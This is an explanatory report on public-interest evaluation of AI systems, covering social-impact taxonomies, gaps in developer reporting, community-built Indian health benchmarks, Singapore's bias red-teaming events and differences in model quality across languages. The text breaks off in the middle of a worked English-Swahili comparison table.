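# Public-interest evaluation of AI systems: testing social impact, language bias and local risks in different countries

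## What public-interest evaluation is and who does it

Public-interest evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on behalf of the people who use them or are subject to their decisions. It aims to inform and protect those people, whereas companies mostly test AI to improve or sell a product. The evaluator may be a university group, a charity, a newspaper or a regulator, and occasionally a developer. The results should help someone decide, for instance, whether a hospital should buy a translation tool or whether a welfare office should keep using a program that flags claims as suspicious.

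Capability benchmarks and tests for catastrophic misuse are better known than public-interest evaluation. Developers compare their models on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics or programming, each with a scoring rule. A high score shows buyers what a model can do under test conditions. Tests for catastrophic misuse measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and how to guard it. A model can do well on both kinds of test and still serve people badly if they write in a language that its developer hardly considered.

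What counts as the public interest is debatable, and several groups have tried to write criteria for it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) draws on five criteria from the researchers Züger and Asghari: a public justification for the system, equality, deliberation or co-design, technical safeguards, and openness to validation. *Impact Matters!* (2026) presents a method, developed with non-governmental organisations, for examining projects that claim to use AI "for good". The method includes ratings that civil society can debate. The criteria in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) include whether the system outperforms the status quo and other available options. They also require a project team to consider how benefits and harms fall on different people and how both change over time.

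### Model, system and deployment

Suppose a clinic in a town where most patients speak Hausa puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions at night. The chatbot uses a model, the trained program that produces the text, which has excellent scores on medical exam questions. A supplier places the model in an application with instructions, the clinic's leaflets and a chat window. The model, the application and the users together make up a system. Once the clinic opens the chat window to patients, the system becomes a deployment, which means a particular institution is using it in a specific place and language.

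Many things can now go wrong that the examination scores would not have revealed. The examination was in English, but the patients type in Hausa on their phones, with hurried spelling. The supplier has instructed the chatbot to refer only urgent cases to the night nurse, so it reassures a mother about her baby's fever without first asking the baby's age, as a nurse would have done. Another answer gives an emergency number from the wrong country. Then the clinic's managers notice that fewer people are calling and cut the night nurse's post, and patients without a smartphone lose the only service they had.

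A tester who asked the finished chatbot questions in Hausa would probably catch the bad advice and the wrong number. But someone has to study the clinic to find the loss of the nurse, which would hurt patients even if every answer were correct.

### What a model test can cover and what appears only in use

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction across the whole field. Thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government met for two workshops, one to sort the possible social impacts and one to examine whether they could be measured. Researchers then spent a year collecting and reviewing existing tests. The resulting taxonomy separates seven dimensions that evaluators can test on a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application,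 from five groups of effects on people and society.

Four of the seven dimensions concern what a model produces:

- Bias, stereotypes and representational harms, such as text that links a nationality with crime.
- Cultural values and sensitive content, which covers hate speech and violent or sexual material. Norms here differ between cultures, so no single standard exists.
- Disparate performance, also called performance disparity, which is a difference in how well a system works for different groups or languages. The evaluator applies the same criteria to every language or accent as to the best-served one, and publishes the results separately instead of averaging them.
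- Privacy and data protection, including whether a model reproduces personal details from its training data.

The remaining three concern making and running a model: financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of the people who label data and screen disturbing material, often for poor pay. Financial costs can depend on language. Models break text into fragments called tokens, and providers commonly charge by the token. Text in a language that was scarce in training tends to break into more tokens, so the clinic might pay more for a question in Hausa than for the same question in English.

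The five groups of effects that appear only in use are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Studying them requires surveys, records and observation. One such effect is overreliance. People tend to trust AI output too much when it looks authoritative or when they are short of time, and both conditions apply to a worried parent at midnight. Solaiman and colleagues also recommend repeating the tests for disparate performance whenever someone adapts a system to a high-risk use, which they say includes medical advice.

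The boundary between the two halves is less clear than the lists suggest. Whether an association is a harmful stereotype depends on where and to whom it appears, yet most bias tests rely on the categories that United States law and United Nations guidelines protect. Much of the work on cultural values treats a country as if it had one culture. A model test can therefore alert the clinic to a likely problem, but a clean result gives the clinic little assurance about Hausa-speaking patients. A good result also doesn't settle whether a use is acceptable, because the same authors insist that no evaluation can justify an application that violates people's rights.

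### The instruments

A benchmark is the cheapest method, because anyone with access to the model can run it again. Open-ended answers need a grader, which can be either human annotators who label the answers against written criteria or an AI judge, a language model that does the same task. An AI judge costs far less, but evaluators must check its accuracy in each language. In red-teaming, people try to make a system break its rules.

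Other methods examine more than a system's answers. An audit checks a particular system, its data and its use against stated criteria, and produces evidence that others can check. An impact assessment, written before or during a system's use, analyses whom the system may harm and what the institution will do about it. Some governments require one. A field trial studies a system in real use, ideally comparing the people who use it with a group that works without it.

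The way an AI system is tested can change how risky it appears. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) compared a set list of prompts, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used the applications for everyday tasks, and scored risk out of 10. A travel planner scored lowest on the set prompts, with 0.72 compared with 2.88 under red-teaming and 2.36 in field testing. A meal planner scored highest on the set prompts, with 6.30 compared with 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The exact figures deserve little weight because the set lists had only five prompts for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, but the disagreement is still a good reason to use more than one method.

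### Who reports on social impact

First-party evaluation is done by a model's developer, and third-party evaluation is done by someone independent of the developer. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how the work divides between the two in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected what developers had published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, added 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards, and interviewed 10 people who build or evaluate models. Of the later sources, 211 came wholly from third parties and 17 wholly from developers. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside those of other companies. The study counted the results for the other companies' models as third-party, so a "third party" here can be a competitor.

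The team scored each report from 0 to 3 on Solaiman and colleagues' seven model-level dimensions. A report scored 0 for a dimension it left out and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 for concrete results without a clear method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. For environmental and financial costs, a report could score 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which an outsider could estimate those costs. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

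Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is real, but the scoring widens it. A developer who published nothing on privacy received a 0 for privacy, while third parties received scores only for tests they had run. The search also admitted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe their methods. Across 186 releases and seven dimensions, developers could have received 1,302 scores at release, but they reported nothing for 873 of these, about two thirds. Where they did report something at release, the average works out at about 1.7. That is still well below the third-party average, but missing reports account for much of the difference.

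| Dimension | Developer releases that reported nothing (of 186) | Third-party results in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Reporting on environmental impact and bias has also declined. The average for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting fell less steadily, dropping to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovering to 1.09 in the next. Averages based on so few models vary widely from quarter to quarter, and the mix of companies changes, so comparisons within one company are more convincing.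 Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Companies sometimes publish results after release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, when a great many people had already chosen to use it.

Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest why. One company employee said that evaluations tend to happen when they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The same person said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies preferred silence to looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because offensive answers can embarrass a company and because testers find it easier to define. Interviewees also described a shortage of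 staff and a lack of sound methods for several dimensions. But a lack of methods cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, since developers had published such figures a few years earlier.

The study has several limits. The scores measure how fully someone reported a test, so a badly designed but thoroughly documented bias test could earn a 3. The study covers only models, not deployments like the clinic's. All ten interviewees worked in the United States, Canada, France or the United Kingdom, and the authors found them through their own contacts. Some of the authors disclose that they had also worked on models or evaluations in the dataset.

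### What only developers can disclose and what outsiders do better

Outside evaluators can test anything visible in a model's answers. They have produced the most thorough work on bias, disparate performance and sensitive content, and they have less reason than the developer to hide a bad result. They may also know languages and places that the developer does not. In practice, they tend to test popular models. Most third-party tests cover American models, followed by Chinese ones, and the study's dataset includes no developers from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America.

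Questioning a model will not reveal how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay, which is why the third-party column for labour contains a zero. Likewise, only the developer can report with authority on the origin of the training data, the cost of training and the computing power used. Outsiders can measure the electricity that an openly available model uses on their own machines, but for a closed model they depend on the company's figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much developers disclose, lists ten companies that publish none of the key environmental information, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta did give an estimate for training, of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developers sometimes lack the facts themselves, because emissions depend on the local power supply and, according to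 one interviewee, some computing providers will not reveal even the postal code of a data centre.

When developers and outsiders can both test a model, they can check each other's results, but only if they test the same things, which they seldom do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. For 180 pairs, both a developer and an outsider had reported results, which allows a fairer comparison of their documentation than the averages of 0.77 and 2.64. Developers had supplied none of the basic settings that a reader would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of an answer, and outsiders had supplied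 only 16.6%.

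## Deciding what to test with the people affected

Before writing any test questions, evaluators have to decide what the results will be used for, which harms to look for and what result would be good enough. They call this stage scoping. Mistakes in scoping are hard to fix, because even a careful test won't detect a harm it wasn't designed to measure. The main reason to do part of the scoping with the people affected, such as patients, tenants or pupils, is that they often know of dangers a researcher would not think of.

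### From a decision to a pass mark

Scoping begins with the decision the results will inform. The managers of the clinic with the Hausa chatbot may be deciding whether to offer the chatbot to patients, which of two suppliers to use, or whether they still need a night nurse. To choose a supplier, they need to test both systems on the same questions, but to decide about the nurse, they need to study what patients do at night. It also helps to ask the managers in advance what result would change their minds, because if they can't think of one, the evaluation probably won't affect their decision.

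Next, the evaluator describes the deployment in a page or two: the model and its version, the supplier's instructions, the languages and devices patients use, and what happens after the chatbot answers. The description should list everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. At the clinic, those affected include the baby with a fever, the nurse, and patients without a smartphone.

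The evaluator then lists possible harms with those people. Questions about their lives work better than questions about AI. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a woman who asks a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her, without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the section of the law under which she can complain. The reply is legally correct and would probably pass a test of legal knowledge, but it ignores her dilemma. A helpline counsellor would more likely offer her a confidential number she can ring at any hour. Once people have made their own list of such failures, the evaluator can check it for gaps against a published one, such as the taxonomy of Solaiman and colleagues. Showing people the published list first tends to steer the conversation.

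The list may include forty harms when there is only enough money to test four. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and how far it can be remedied. By these criteria, false reassurance about a feverish baby should be tested before clumsy grammar, even if clumsy grammar is far more common. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken, draws on the UN principles in its framework for testing models. The evaluator should also record which harms will not be tested, so that nobody assumes they were tested and not found.

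Each remaining harm has to be defined as something a grader can see in an answer. "Unsafe advice" is too vague for two graders to agree on, but they can both check whether the chatbot reassured the parent of a feverish child without first asking the child's age.

Finally, the evaluator writes down the comparison and the pass mark before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the comparison that makes the system look best, or the threshold that it happened to reach. The natural comparison for the clinic is the service that patients have now, so the night nurse could answer the same questions and the graders could mark both sets without knowing which is which. Dangerous errors need a separate limit, because good grammar can offset bad medical advice in an average score. A lower limit requires a larger test. If the chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 60 questions, its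 true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to answer about 300 questions without a dangerous error.

### Measuring the right thing

Official guidance on some of these steps appeared in 2026. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who want to run existing tests with automatic grading. The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It asks evaluators to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, then define the "measurement construct", the specific concept or ability they want to measure, and then examine construct validity, the degree to which the test measures it.

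The evaluator should define exactly what is being tested, state what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately. For example, the clinic's chatbot needs both medical knowledge and good Hausa. If it does badly on a Hausa health test, the evaluator should also ask the same questions in English to find out which of the two is missing. The chatbot must also be able to advise a worried parent who has left out half the facts, an ability the model's exam scores did not measure.

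Many evaluators will start from a published benchmark. The International Network recommends reading the test questions where possible, instead of relying on the benchmark's description. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark is not so easy or so hard that all the models score about the same, and consider whether developers may have trained their models on its contents. Before choosing a pass mark, they should decide which mistakes matter more. A hiring tool that rejects fewer strong candidates will usually let more weak ones through. Similarly, if the clinic's chatbot refers every fever to the nurse, it will miss no emergency among those patients, but she will spend much of the night seeing people with colds.

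Automatic grading also threatens validity because it encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. A program can check whether an answer contains the right emergency number, but it will have more trouble judging whether a frightened mother would understand the answer and act on it. The Network therefore asks evaluators to justify using automation and to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

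The guidance leaves out much of what a public-interest evaluator needs. It doesn't cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Nor does it cover measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which seems to rule out most tests for bias. The clinic is unlikely to find a ready-made test of night-time health advice in Hausa, so its evaluator would have to go beyond the guidance almost immediately.

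### Why the list differs between countries

A list of harms that fits one country may miss important ones in another, because people use the same models for different work. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were typically more cautious. Where lawyers, teachers or journalists are in short supply, models have started to substitute for them, which raises both the possible benefit and the harm if the model is wrong.

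In Singapore's small claims tribunals, people appear without lawyers and a chatbot explains how to file documents. An evaluator there would focus on procedural advice, because no lawyer will catch a mistake. Legal professionals in Singapore and Qatar use models to translate interviews, so mistranslated statements are a more pressing concern for them. Journalists in South Africa use models for routine stories such as match reports, where a wrong score is embarrassing but easy to correct. In Mexico, some schools have a single computer and some teachers have received no guidance on AI, so a test of the model's answers would miss the pupils who cannot access it.

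The interviews show that these uses exist, but 56 people in 24 countries, little more than two per country, are too few to show how common they are. The study's definition of the Global South also includes rich countries such as Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so a shortage of professionals cannot explain every example. None of the companies interviewed reported having evaluated harms in numerous countries at once.

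### Samiksha, a health benchmark built with its users

Samiksha, an Indian project, has carried out most of the scoping steps for health chatbots. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which Microsoft Research India, CIP and Karya ran from June to August 2025. Karya pays people across India, many of them in rural or low-income communities, to produce and check language data.

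The team first interviewed five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran a chatbot. They asked what people wanted to know about their health, whom they usually turned to, and whether relying on AI or the internet had ever led to harm. They also showed the organisations hypothetical questions and asked what would be good and bad signs in a reply. The team had hoped to collect questions paired with marking instructions, but got only a few, along with a lot of unstructured advice about stigma, families and earlier technology projects. They instead sorted their notes into 15 themes and broadened these into eight topics, such as maternal health, chronic illness and care of older relatives.

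Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, 270 in each language. Some were questions that an exam board would be unlikely to think of. One worker had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked whether it was true. Another asked how to control diabetes without taking tablets. A third asked what to do when the older women at home said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevented it.

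The workers also adapted 260 questions from a chatbot's logs into each language, which added another 780. These worked less well because they came from longer conversations and often lacked the necessary context. The team's sample questions also skewed what some workers wrote. After seeing one about snake bites, several wrote about rat bites.

The organisations' advice also shaped the marking scheme. Raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions about each reply: whether it was clear and fluent, helpful and relevant, apparently accurate, and complete without being wordy. They recorded a spoken explanation for each rating. In a separate task, they chose which of two replies they preferred. Three models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, answered about half of the combined set. The graders were 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, and two AI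 judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself.

The AI judges gave almost every answer top marks. People were stricter and penalised missing information, factual errors and poor language that the AI judges tended to overlook. People and AI judges broadly agreed on how the models ranked by average rating, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last, but they hardly agreed on individual answers. The correlation between AI and human ratings was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with about 0.40 between the two AI judges. This is partly because the AI judges gave so many top marks, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad. Still, a developer who used only the AI judges would have learned roughly which model was best but almost nothing about which answers needed fixing.

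The pilot also shows how the quality being tested can change between an interview and a marking scheme. The organisations had stressed that people rarely give full information at first, and that a chatbot should ask for it before advising. None of the four criteria covers this, and a rater judging whether a reply "directly" addresses the question might even mark a chatbot down for asking a question first. The accuracy criterion relied on the raters' general knowledge, so it measured whether advice sounded right to a lay person, and a confident but wrong answer about diabetes could score well.

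### The larger version and its predecessor

Karya released the results of a much larger version in December 2025, according to its *End of The Year 2025*. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a benchmark of 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. The team consulted 14 organisations. AI judges graded 17 models, and native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of 14 of those models.

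Lay raters had struggled to judge accuracy, so the team instead asked them whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it only after checking, or want an expert to check it. Lay people can answer this honestly, but it measures trust rather than accuracy, and people can trust a wrong answer. Expert workshops partly made up for this, with eleven experts from six organisations rating a small selection of answers on criteria including accuracy and safety. In the health workshop, experts objected to replies that suggested yoga or home treatments alongside advice to seek medical help, because a patient who is afraid of a diagnosis may choose the home treatment and delay getting help.

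GPT-5's rank depended heavily on what the graders were asked to do. AI judges ranked it first of the 14 models, while people who rated answers one at a time ranked it last, a contrast Bhat and colleagues call the "GPT-5 paradox". Yet people who compared two answers side by side ranked it second, behind Google's Gemma 3. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon, which may explain the difference. People rating single answers deduct marks for each fault, including excessive length, but the same answer might still look better than a thinner one beside it. The single ratings were also close together, with the best model averaging 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 3 and GPT-5 about 2.43.

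That overall score is an average of four marks, for content, language, trust and local knowledge, so it can hide a low mark on one of them. If a rater would not trust an answer without an expert but finds it faultless in the other three respects, the answer still scores 2.5, which is higher than GPT-5's average.

Local raters noticed problems that an outsider could easily have missed. Some Bengali answers recommended bKash and Nagad, two Bangladeshi payment services, to people in India, and another relied on Bangladeshi labour law. The researchers had not told the models where the users lived, but a real Indian service could easily do so. The errors are therefore a useful warning to anyone building such a service, but their frequency in the test is a poor estimate of how often users would see them.

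An earlier exercise, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), also involved Microsoft and Karya. It collected about 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in 10 Indian languages, using only 20 questions per language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. The number of questions was small because the team compared every pair of models in a language on every question. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so 20 questions require 2,100 comparisons. The team repeated a tenth of these as a check and had three people judge each comparison, including the repeats, for a total of 6,930 judgements. With 200 questions, a single language would have needed about 69,000. Samiksha has far more questions, but its raters saw only a sample of the answers.

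Watts and colleagues also compared how well the AI judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For choices between two answers, kappa was 0.54 among people and 0.49 between people and the AI judge. For ratings of single answers, it was 0.49 and 0.31, and agreement with the AI judge fell to 0.24 on the cultural questions. The AI judge therefore agreed with people almost as well as another person did when picking the better of two answers, but much less well when rating one on its own. Its agreement was lowest on the cultural questions, for which an evaluator most needs local people.

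### Expert-written tests and red-teaming events

Experts can also write the test. Bhat and colleagues compare Samiksha with MedMCQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. A typical MedMCQA question describes a 30-year-old man with sudden chest pain that spreads to his left arm and asks for the most likely diagnosis. Doctors can confirm the right answer, a computer can grade it, and every model gets the same task. Samiksha's comparable example is a patient whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything, and who wants to change doctors without awkwardness. That question has no answer key, so the evaluation depends on who grades it. Expert tests can also be local. African medical schools and health organisations contributed to AfriMed-QA, which contains short-answer and multiple-choice questions set in African healthcare.

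Who should decide what to test depends on the harm. Doctors should write and grade questions about drug doses or danger signs in a newborn, because a lay majority can be wrong about both. Patients know better than doctors what they would ask, how they would phrase it and whether they could follow the advice. The clinic's evaluator would want parents to write the questions and a Hausa-speaking doctor to define what makes an answer dangerous.

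Red-teaming events involve outsiders differently, by inviting them to provoke failures. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held one with Humane Intelligence, a New York organisation. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an in-person event for 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in areas such as culture and languages. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. They used everyday requests, in English and in regional languages, to try to draw out stereotypes from four models.

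In workshops before the event, the organisers and participants agreed on the three most important bias concerns in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. IMDA also recommends consulting people in each country on the guide for graders, so that the threshold for "harmful" matches local expectations. Singapore Law Watch reported in *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* that the models gave offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. The stereotypes varied with the setting. Race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026).

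A second edition of the challenge tested applications instead of models. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether the applications would leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider reports that the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

An event like this is good at discovering harms, since dozens of people who know different cultures can try many ideas in a day. But because participants set out to make the model fail, their success rate depends on their skill and persistence and is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would encounter those harms. An evaluator can use an event to list the harms and then build a benchmark to count them. The participants may also be far from typical. The six people who attended from Japan in 2024 came from two universities, a national research institute,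 the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

### Does participation improve an evaluation?

None of these projects tested that claim directly. Doing so would mean running a community-built test and an expert-built one on the same systems and seeing which better predicted the problems people had when using them. The evidence so far is indirect. Hamna and colleagues cite a study by Melissa Hall and others, which found that people living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped images of it as representative. This is a good reason to use local graders, but it does not show that communities should choose the topics or write the criteria.

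The pilot's 15 question-writers may not have represented "the community" well. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 11 were women, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They had done digital work for Karya before. Their questions about the care of older people came from the relatives of older people, and people who could not read or use a smartphone were unlikely to take part. Pariksha had a similar problem on a larger scale. Microsoft's project page for *PARIKSHA* describes the workers as people who "represent the average Indian", but Watts and colleagues collected no information about them except that they were native speakers of the languages they graded.

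The usual alternative, though, is a few researchers or an examination board, who are even less like the patients. How much the objection matters also depends on what the evaluator claims. A single participant can reveal that families and hospitals give conflicting advice on breastfeeding, but fifteen are too few to show how common that conflict is or which model Indians prefer. To make claims about a whole population, an evaluator must record who took part and recruit the kinds of people who are missing, perhaps by letting them speak their questions instead of typing them. Hamna and colleagues planned to recruit a wider range of people for the larger version.

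Civil-society organisations raise a related difficulty because they speak for others. In *Jhilmil*, the Collective Intelligence Project worked through them because they know the setting and the subject, and have strong incentives to influence how AI develops. Those incentives can also distort the scope of an evaluation. Four of the five organisations in the pilot ran chatbots and the fifth was planning for one or considering it, so they were unlikely to question whether people needed a chatbot. One did report that its chatbot had not become popular because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search Google. That is important evidence for anyone deciding whether to buy such a system, but a benchmark of chatbot answers does not measure it.

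Many of the representatives themselves cautioned that "We cannot speak on behalf of users". They also disagreed with one another. One saw value in a reassuring answer even if it was slightly misleading, while another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. An average score would hide this disagreement, so an evaluator should report it and let the institution that runs the chatbot defend its choice. Combining the organisations' advice with questions from individual workers gives some protection, since each can reveal what the other left out. Paying the organisations would help too, because small ones can least afford to work unpaid. The five in the pilot received no payment. Hamna and colleagues said that they would pay organisations as the work expanded, but those in the larger version were also unpaid.

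The last objection is that local tests are hard to compare. In the larger Samiksha, native speakers wrote separate questions for each language. Bhat and colleagues report an average human rating of 2.65 for Hindi and lower averages for Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi. Models may be worse in those languages, but the questions may also have been harder or the raters stricter. A hospital in Gujarat that is choosing a model only needs to compare models within one language. That comparison is safer, provided that the models answer the same questions and similar raters grade them.

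A ministry or developer that wants to compare languages could add a small set of questions that mean the same thing in every language and keep the locally written ones for everything else, though translated questions have their own weaknesses. Countries can also share the procedure without sharing the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Sri Lanka has run a small version of Samiksha, and that Brazil and Uganda have shown interest. These countries' scores will not be comparable with India's unless they agree on some common questions and train their raters in the same way before they begin.

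## Measuring how well a system works in different languages

The larger Samiksha showed that a lower score in one language than in another may come from the questions or the graders instead of the model. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs to know why models do worse in some languages and how results depend on the way the questions were written.

### Why quality differs

Models learn mostly from text on the internet, and much of that is in English. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts English at 42.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. Russian is second at 6.2%. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text or speech, however many people speak it. Hausa, Swahili and Zulu are low-resource, though they have far more speakers than Catalan, Finnish and Swedish, which have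 plenty of digital text.

Some of the missing material already exists, but nobody has licensed it. In Malawi, the National Language Data Trust signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The World Bank reports that these agreements raised the supply of good Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary estimated cost of less than $10 per hour of audio.

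Developers then refine a model with sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. If few raters work in Hausa, the model has to rely on what it learned from ratings in other languages, and it may miss what a clear or suitably cautious reply sounds like in Hausa. Sometimes a model doesn't reply in the right language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sometimes refused or switched to English when prompted in African languages.

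Dialects cause similar problems within a language. Most Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in daily life, but developers tend to train and test models on the formal written language. In one study cited by the World Bank, replacing a single key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%. A good score on an Arabic test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model works for someone who uses Egyptian dialect.

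How a model splits text into tokens adds to the problem. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge the sequences that appeared most often in training. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three. The three-character Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") can therefore take up to nine tokens if the tokeniser has learned no merges for it, while "hello" usually takes one.

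Suppose a typical exchange with the clinic's chatbot takes 400 tokens in English and 600 in Hausa. A budget that covers 30,000 exchanges a month in English covers only 20,000 in Hausa. The extra tokens also use more of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the chatbot has less room for the clinic's leaflets and may lose the start of a long conversation. An evaluator can measure the difference cheaply by sending the same questions in both languages and comparing the token counts on the bill.

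Token counts can also distort a test. If the evaluator limits answers to 500 tokens, the English answer may fit while the Hausa one stops mid-sentence and loses marks for being incomplete.

### Translating questions or writing new ones

Translating an English test is the quickest way to cover many languages. Because every language gets the same questions, the evaluator can compare the scores directly if the translations are good. But a translated test also keeps the concerns of the people who wrote the original. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English might not include the questions that Indian patients have about the symptoms and treatment of tuberculosis.

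An adapted test keeps the structure of each question but changes details such as the currency, the emergency number or the name of a medicine. This makes the questions more realistic, but each change can also make a question easier or harder. A question about a well-known American painkiller doesn't test the same knowledge as one about a local brand that hardly appears online. If the score drops, the evaluator has learned something useful about the service but can't attribute the drop to language alone.

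Questions that speakers write from scratch, as in Samiksha, come closest to what people would ask, though they suit comparisons within one language better than comparisons between languages. Some evidence suggests that local tests are worth the extra work. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found a correlation of 0.68 between results on localised tests and local people's judgements, compared with 0.47 for translated tests. The correlation also varied by subject. It was 0.70 to 0.85 for science and maths tests, but only 0.11 to 0.30 for some older question-answering tests. Translation probably affects an arithmetic problem less than a question about family law.

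Cohere's *Global MMLU* translates MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, into 42 languages, with people verifying the result. Human checking should catch garbled wording, but a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law after it is translated into Yoruba. Evaluators who use such a test should mark the questions that depend on one country's law, history or customs and score them separately.

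OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 Indian languages, including Indian English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people use online. The 261 experts who wrote the questions included journalists, scholars and a chess grandmaster. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. An AI judge checks which criteria a model's answer meets, and the score is the share of the available points it earns.

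For IndQA, OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but a score of 40% would not mean that a model fails 60% of ordinary questions about Indian life. The filter could also hide differences between languages. If the models had failed half of the draft questions in Odia and a fifth in Hindi, the final sets would contain only hard questions in both languages, and the scores might look alike. The share of draft questions kept in each language would be more informative. OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages. It also warns that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage.

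For African languages, the best-known suites include IrokoBench, which tests language understanding, maths and general knowledge. AfroBench-Lite covers a broader range, with seven tasks. One is identifying the topic of a text, which Google's Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Translation was harder because the model had to write the language as well as understand it. The clinic's chatbot also has to write, so a good score for sorting Hausa texts by topic would be weak evidence that it works well in Hausa.

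### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 questions in English and the same 500 in Swahili. The model answers 440 correctly in English (88%) and 400 in Swahili (80%).

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 380 | 60 | 440 |
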